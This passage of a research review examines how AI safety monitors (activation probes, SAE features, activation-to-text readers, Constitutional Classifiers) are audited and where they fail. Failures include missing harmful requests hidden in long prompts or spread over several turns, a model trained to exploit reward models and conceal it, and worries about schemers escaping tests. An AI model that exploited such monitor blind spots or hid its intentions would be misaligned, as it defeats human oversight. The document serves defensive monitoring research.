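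The score requires a new probe for each data set left out, so it is closer to a behavioural test than to inspection. Fomin's results show how little a simpler check would have achieved. One such check is whether a feature is active more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones:

| Retention | Less than 1.5 times as often | At least 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Low (shortcut) | 8 | 6 |
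| High (stable) | 13 | 23 |

An auditor who distrusted every feature in the first column would reject 21 features, 13 of them stable, and miss six of the 14 shortcuts. Fomin calls those six context-dependent. They separate the two classes well overall only because of the particular mix of data sets. One of them kept only 3% of its coefficient when one data set was left out.

### Plausible features in a flagged prompt

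Fomin also lists the ten features that contributed most when a probe correctly flagged a role-play prompt asking about explosives. Most of the descriptions look reassuring, such as "Toxic roleplay", "Harmful AI responses" and "Chemical/explosive". But the third-largest contribution came from a feature described as "Non-English/encoding", and two others were described as "Garbled characters" and "Multilingual", even though the prompt was in plain English. The descriptions may be wrong, or the probe may have picked up traces of a training set that consists of attacks in several languages, but the list alone is not enough to tell which.

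The list of the ten features with the largest contributions also gives a poor account of how close the decision was. The probe adds up all the features' contributions and a constant, then converts the total $s$ into a score of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Its score for this prompt was 0.896, which corresponds to a total of about 2.2, but the ten listed contributions add up to 59.7. The constant and the unlisted features must therefore have contributed about −57.5.

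As a remedy, Fomin proposes multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, so that features tied to one data set fall in the ranking. This changed the 20 top-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Fomin did not test whether people find the new rankings more useful, leaving that to future research.

### Why the standard fixes failed

A separate classifier identified which of the 18 data sets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore have learned to recognize a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness. The classifier's accuracy does not prove that the probe did, because harmfulness itself helps identify the data set. A request for a weapon is far more likely to come from a collection of harmful prompts than from a collection of office emails.

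This overlap makes the problem hard to fix. Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows how much each one changed average accuracy on data sets left out of training.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalise a network if its internal features reveal the data set | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Give smaller data sets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
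| Balance the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 flagged SAE features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identified the data sets must also have contained useful information about harm. Some effects were much larger than the average of −1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a collection of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on the attacks in tool output.

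When Fomin removed the 14 flagged features from the Llama probe, the probe's mean AUC on data sets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that the flagged shortcuts caused the gap between cross-validation and the harder test. An auditor could identify a real shortcut, remove it and still have a monitor that performs just as badly on new data.

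### Removing features by human judgement

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is possible only if a developer has several data sets. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a method called SHIFT that needs only one, because a person decides which features to remove. It has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Read examples of text on which each feature is active and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
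3. Switch off the irrelevant features inside the language model.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies, using a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They inspected 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.

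| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the retraining used only male professors and female nurses. The human judgements worked at least as well as an automatic selection based on gender labels. The researchers could not do the same with individual neurons, because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

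This is the strongest evidence that inspection can repair a classifier, but the task was favourable. The researchers had created the link with gender themselves, so they knew which cue to expect. In principle, SHIFT could also remove an unknown cue, because the inspector only has to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. But relevance is easier to judge when classifying professions than when detecting harm. A feature for role-play, for example, helps detect some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) but is also active in many innocent stories. SHIFT also cannot remove a shortcut that the SAE fails to capture.

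Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar idea with larger models and gained much less. For three tasks on which SAE probes did badly with altered data, they took the eight features that differed most between the classes. One language model described the features and another, o1, ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight features, although the paper's wording is contradictory.

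These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC when the data changed. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were not the main reason for the failures. The features themselves often did not generalise to the new data, as with the one that recognised "living room" only in English. Fomin also got only a small gain from removing flagged features from the Gemma probe. SHIFT did better, possibly because a single strong cue accounted for most of the original classifier's errors.

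### Whether readable monitors are less accurate

Developers could avoid some of this work by building monitors from SAE features, since an auditor could then look up the description of each feature the monitor uses. This approach would be most attractive if such monitors were as accurate as ordinary probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes usually did not beat the alternatives. SAE probes that read only the last token did so on 2.2% of data sets. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, a technique called max-pooling, the share rose to 19.6%. But an ordinary probe can also combine information from several tokens, by learning how much weight to give each one. When the comparison included ordinary probes that did this, the share fell to 8.7%.

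Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported more favourable results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Working at OpenAI, they used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. With enough training examples, max-pooled SAE probes generally outperformed ordinary last-token probes. For harassment, a probe with only ten SAE features was competitive, and a person could easily inspect that many.

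The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that max-pooling was crucial for SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing did not compare SAE probes with an ordinary probe that learns how to weight the tokens. In the other study, that comparison removed more than half of the SAE advantage. Tillman and Mossing also found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data in two of four comparisons, most clearly when they trained the probes on English and tested them on other languages.

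Adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training an ordinary probe on the activations that followed gave more reliable results. This method matched or improved on a probe without the question in all four comparisons on unfamiliar data, but it takes more compute to run and does not make the probe easier to interpret.

Which type of probe works better also depends on the language model. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, ordinary probes outperformed SAE probes on Llama (AUC 0.912 against 0.838), but the SAE probe was more accurate on Gemma (76.2% against 68.3%).

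### Translating activations into text

SAE descriptions are short and come from a fixed list of features. Researchers have therefore begun to train language models that take activations as input and describe them in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced one kind, which is trained to answer any question about an activation, such as what instruction the original model had received. The training combines questions with known answers, classification tasks and the prediction of nearby text.

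Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a kind at the AI company Anthropic that needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is close to the original. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

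$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A tool that describes activations in words can show what an activation contains, but the monitor may use only part of that content. If a monitor flags a prompt and the description includes both weapons and a formal tone, either could have caused the flag. An auditor would still have to vary the two separately to find out which affects the monitor's output.

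The reader is also a trained model, so it may have learned shortcuts of its own. It may describe what similar activations usually contain instead of what the one it is reading contains, and its fluent English makes such errors hard to notice. Researchers have tried several ways to check its descriptions.

### Claims that do not match the text

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation, and so allow a good reconstruction, yet still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues that nothing in the training objective forces the description to be faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this. Because the objective alone does not keep the descriptions readable, they first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised large departures from that style.

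They also checked whether the two models were communicating in a private code. If the verbalizer had hidden information in its choice of words, rewording the description should have ruined the reconstruction. Paraphrasing it, translating it into French or reordering its points made little difference, so a hidden code is unlikely.

Many of the claims, however, were false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four readers that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and compare these with the text that had produced the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example from their own reader for Qwen, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description showed that the passage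 was about a real name, but it gave three invented names.

The descriptions were still useful. A second language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the texts. The high error rate may also overstate the problem, because a claim about what the model is planning to write may be true even if the text doesn't show it. But the invented names were plainly wrong, and an auditor cannot check claims about a model's reasoning as easily as names.

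It is unclear whether more training increases the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They reduced the increase by rewarding descriptions that helped remove noise from an activation, instead of rewarding a single best reconstruction.

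In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones in the autoencoder's descriptions. This made claims about the text considerably more accurate when they did it near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout. The judge could verify only claims about the text, so the reward does not directly make claims about the model's reasoning more truthful.

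Repetition helps separate true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked a reader ten times to name a word that a model had learned to keep secret. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met this standard.

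### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

An activation reader's description may be true and still reveal nothing beyond the original text. The reader could roughly reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving a language model only the text. That model matched or beat the activation readers on standard tests, so success on those tests does not show that a reader has access to information that isn't in the text.

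Bazzani and Mossing designed a harder test. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions but replaced the text with the reader's descriptions of Qwen's own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the questions, so the descriptions contained information that it did not report when given the text. The test would be less informative for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was already much more accurate with the text alone.

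### Changing the description to change the behaviour

If a description is accurate, editing it should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyme. The description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

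In another test, a system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice but argue that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

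A similar dispute concerns evaluation awareness. The reader mentioned tests more often when the model was taking one than when it was doing real work, and less often after the researchers rewrote test questions to look realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that tracks benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. This is a serious possibility, because Devbunova's probe labelled ordinary requests as tests once they had a benchmark's layout. One of the realistic rewrites also changed the format, turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message.

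### Finding a cause that nobody had named

The most encouraging results come from cases where other evidence confirmed an explanation suggested by the reader's output. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The reader's descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not, and they later found such examples. The model had apparently learned to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and confirming it required a search of the training data.

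They also tested the reader on a model with a planted behavior. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, agents with the reader could identify the cause, but agents with an SAE could not do so reliably. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

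The result depended on reading the right layer, because the output of a reader for a later layer did not mention reward models. Agents with the reader also did not find significantly more of the odd habits than agents without it. The researchers had revised the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured the agents with the reader.

Bazzani and Mossing tested something closer to shortcut detection. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A second language model then judged from the reader's description whether the square had caused the error. The second model's performance improved during the first 100 rounds of the reader's training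 but not afterwards, and none of the improvements to the reader helped.

They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input. As support, they cite an earlier comparison in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone did. An auditor who suspects a shortcut needs to know whether such an edit would change the behaviour, and for now editing the input and running the model again is the more dependable way to find out.

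## What developers report about monitors in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both run learned monitors on real traffic and have published test results for some of them. In several of these tests, the harmful or harmless examples came from sources the developers had kept out of training. Nearly all the evidence concerns the monitors' outputs, so it shows where the monitors fail more clearly than which features they use.

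### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, but do not check its replies. Google DeepMind drew on this research when it added probes to Gemini products, but the published error rates are for the research versions.

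Cybersecurity experts selected the attack prompts, while most of the ordinary prompts came from user traffic and Gemini's own training data. A probe could therefore have learned to tell the sources apart, as early malware detectors learned to recognise Microsoft's programs. However, the experts also selected harmless security requests, such as questions about a famous data breach. A probe that recognised only the experts' prompts, or only the topic, would also flag these. The probe that the researchers chose for further experiments flagged 6.7% of them and caught 91.4% of short attacks, so it had learned more than either shortcut. It still flagged harmless security requests more often than ordinary short prompts, of which it flagged only 0.7%.

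Two precautions made the tests more informative. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product than the training traffic. The researchers also excluded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts because they contained requests from the training data. Otherwise, a probe could have done well by recognising familiar requests, much as traffic classifiers recognised familiar connections.

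### Short requests in very long prompts

The worst failures came when researchers placed a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code. Harmless test prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, the table includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
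|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (learned token weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two rows suggest that averaging, rather than a shortcut, caused the drop from catching 86% of attacks to catching 1%. Both linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. In an average over 900,000 tokens, a 90-token request has a weight of one in 10,000, so even a very high score for the request hardly changes the result. MalConv's designers chose max-pooling to avoid the same kind of dilution.

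Taking the highest score has a drawback, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless token to score highly. One probe that relied on maximum values caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The selected probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In simplified form, its score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

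where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight. This probe did well on long prompts although its training data contained only short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Other changes helped less or added cost. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the overall error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with a difference of about 4 points from the choice of design. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts that the first monitor was least certain about produced a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

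The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that became harmful over several turns, and it flagged 11% of harmless conversations written to resemble them. The training set contained only 41 such attacks, which may explain many of these errors. All the monitors also missed some requests that the researchers had disguised.

The overall error rate can hide such failures because it gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The attention probe that missed 88% of attacks in long prompts had an overall error of only 3.5%. The paper lists weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security requests, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks.

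Kramár and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes' design and training data. Their paper's main text describes no attempt to identify the features the probes had learned. Their colleagues Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of their team's work on safeguards against misuse is unpublished, so the company may have done checks that outsiders cannot see. They also say the team moved most of its interpretability research away from SAEs after mainly negative results in practical applications.

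### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is acceptable. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and replies. Its tests included kinds of attack absent from the training data.

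In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the protected model. In the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

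Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. To avoid this, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weight each position's contribution to the training error by

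$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average at position $t$. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, a position in the later passage counts about 400 times as much ($e^6$). Training then puts little pressure on the probe to flag the opening. In a harmless conversation, the same rule gives a confident false alarm a large penalty.

This method focuses training on the passages that best predict the label, but it cannot ensure those passages are the harmful ones. The probe could still learn the writing style of the language models that produced the synthetic data.

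One test makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 conversations by red-teamers, people who try to get around safeguards so that developers can improve them, who had not contributed to the training data. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, the best probe allowed an attack success rate of about 1.4%. A probe that detected only the style of the synthetic data would probably have done much worse.

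The test is less useful for ruling out topic or adversarial tone as shortcuts, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different people. A stricter test would also include harmless science questions from the same red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but they give no figures. The probe may rely partly on scientific vocabulary, or such requests may be close to the boundary.

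They also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They infer that the probe uses complementary signals, which would explain why combining probes with text classifiers worked well. They do not report inspecting the probe to identify those signals.

### How often the classifiers refuse requests

Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The probe had flagged about 110 times as many, so the combined score cleared more than 99% of the conversations the probe flagged.

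Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% for the first version. The earlier figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When they ran their own implementation of the older design on production traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. By this comparison, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, rather than the almost 90% implied by the 0.38% figure. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more compute.

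The 0.05% refusal rate is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all requests, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful. But the refusal rate could be much higher for a particular group of users. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, the system would refuse 5% of them.

Red-teamers also spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found serious weaknesses less often than in the three earlier designs. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic has since built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Such tests are good at finding harmful requests that a monitor misses. They are less suited to finding shortcuts, because red-teamers usually change many things at once and have little reason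 to look for false alarms.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's activations into written descriptions, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers have found invented details in such descriptions, which is consistent with Lindsey's assessment.

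The most detailed public evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used one of these tools to investigate Claude models before release. An investigator can read several descriptions, form a hypothesis and test it. When Claude unexpectedly answered in Russian, for example, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one English message. Claude still answered in Russian, so that word alone had not caused the switch. A production monitor has to classify many conversations without such follow-up, so its error rates could be very different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not identify their tool as the one behind the production monitors.

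### Which audits are public

The table compares the public evidence for the three systems.

| System | Held-out sources | Altered inputs | Inspection of learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Harmless traffic from another Google product | Disguised requests; requests surrounded by code | None in the main text |
| Constitutional Classifiers with a probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | Attacks by red-teamers who had not contributed to training | No controlled test; extensive red-teaming | None |
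| Anthropic's activation-to-text monitors (Lindsey) | No known public results | No known public results for the monitors; some for a related tool | No known public results |

The gaps in the last column are not evidence that the monitors rely on shortcuts. The companies may have inspected the monitors privately, decided that behavioural tests were a better use of time, or withheld results that would help attackers. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

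A test with closely matched harmful and harmless requests, like Schwarz's, would be a useful addition to the public record. Google DeepMind's harmless security requests come closest, but the researchers did not match them individually with attacks. Companies could publish the test's error rates without publishing the prompts.

### When inspection is the only audit available

Developers can test each of these monitors as well as inspect it. They can write requests for dangerous help, or hire people to do so, and count how many the monitor catches. They can measure false alarms even more easily by running the monitor on ordinary traffic and reviewing what it flags.

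Behavioural testing becomes much weaker when developers have few or no confirmed examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Suppose a monitor catches all $n$ of the available examples, and these are independent and representative. The highest miss rate $q$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

$q$ is about 1% with 300 examples but 45% with five, so developers would learn little from a perfect result on five about how often the monitor misses the behaviour. With no examples, they can still measure false alarms but not misses.

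Developers can create examples of deliberate deception by telling a model to lie or training one to misbehave, but a monitor that catches these examples may miss deception that arises in another way. Shah and Farquhar think evaluations that would work on a deceptive model are hugely important but seem very intractable. Their team has built tests that put a model in realistic situations from actual use and record whether it attempts sabotage. They expect very competent schemers to escape these tests, but think the tests may catch earlier, less capable ones. Any examples collected this way would therefore come mostly from the models that are easiest to catch.

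Labels can also be unavailable because nobody can observe what the monitor is supposed to detect. For example, nobody can check directly whether Claude privately believes it is being tested, so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic inputs, they had to assume what Claude would believe in each case.

Such cases may become more common as models write down less of their reasoning, because reviewers who label conversations by reading them would have less evidence of a model's intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

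Developers can build a detector without labelled examples, but they still need some to measure how well it works. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons in open-weight models by examining the text that activated them and their effects on the model's output. The resulting detectors generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap could make this comparison because labelled examples of harmful text exist. For a behaviour with no such examples, developers could still use inspection to pick out promising neurons, but they could not measure how much the detector would miss.
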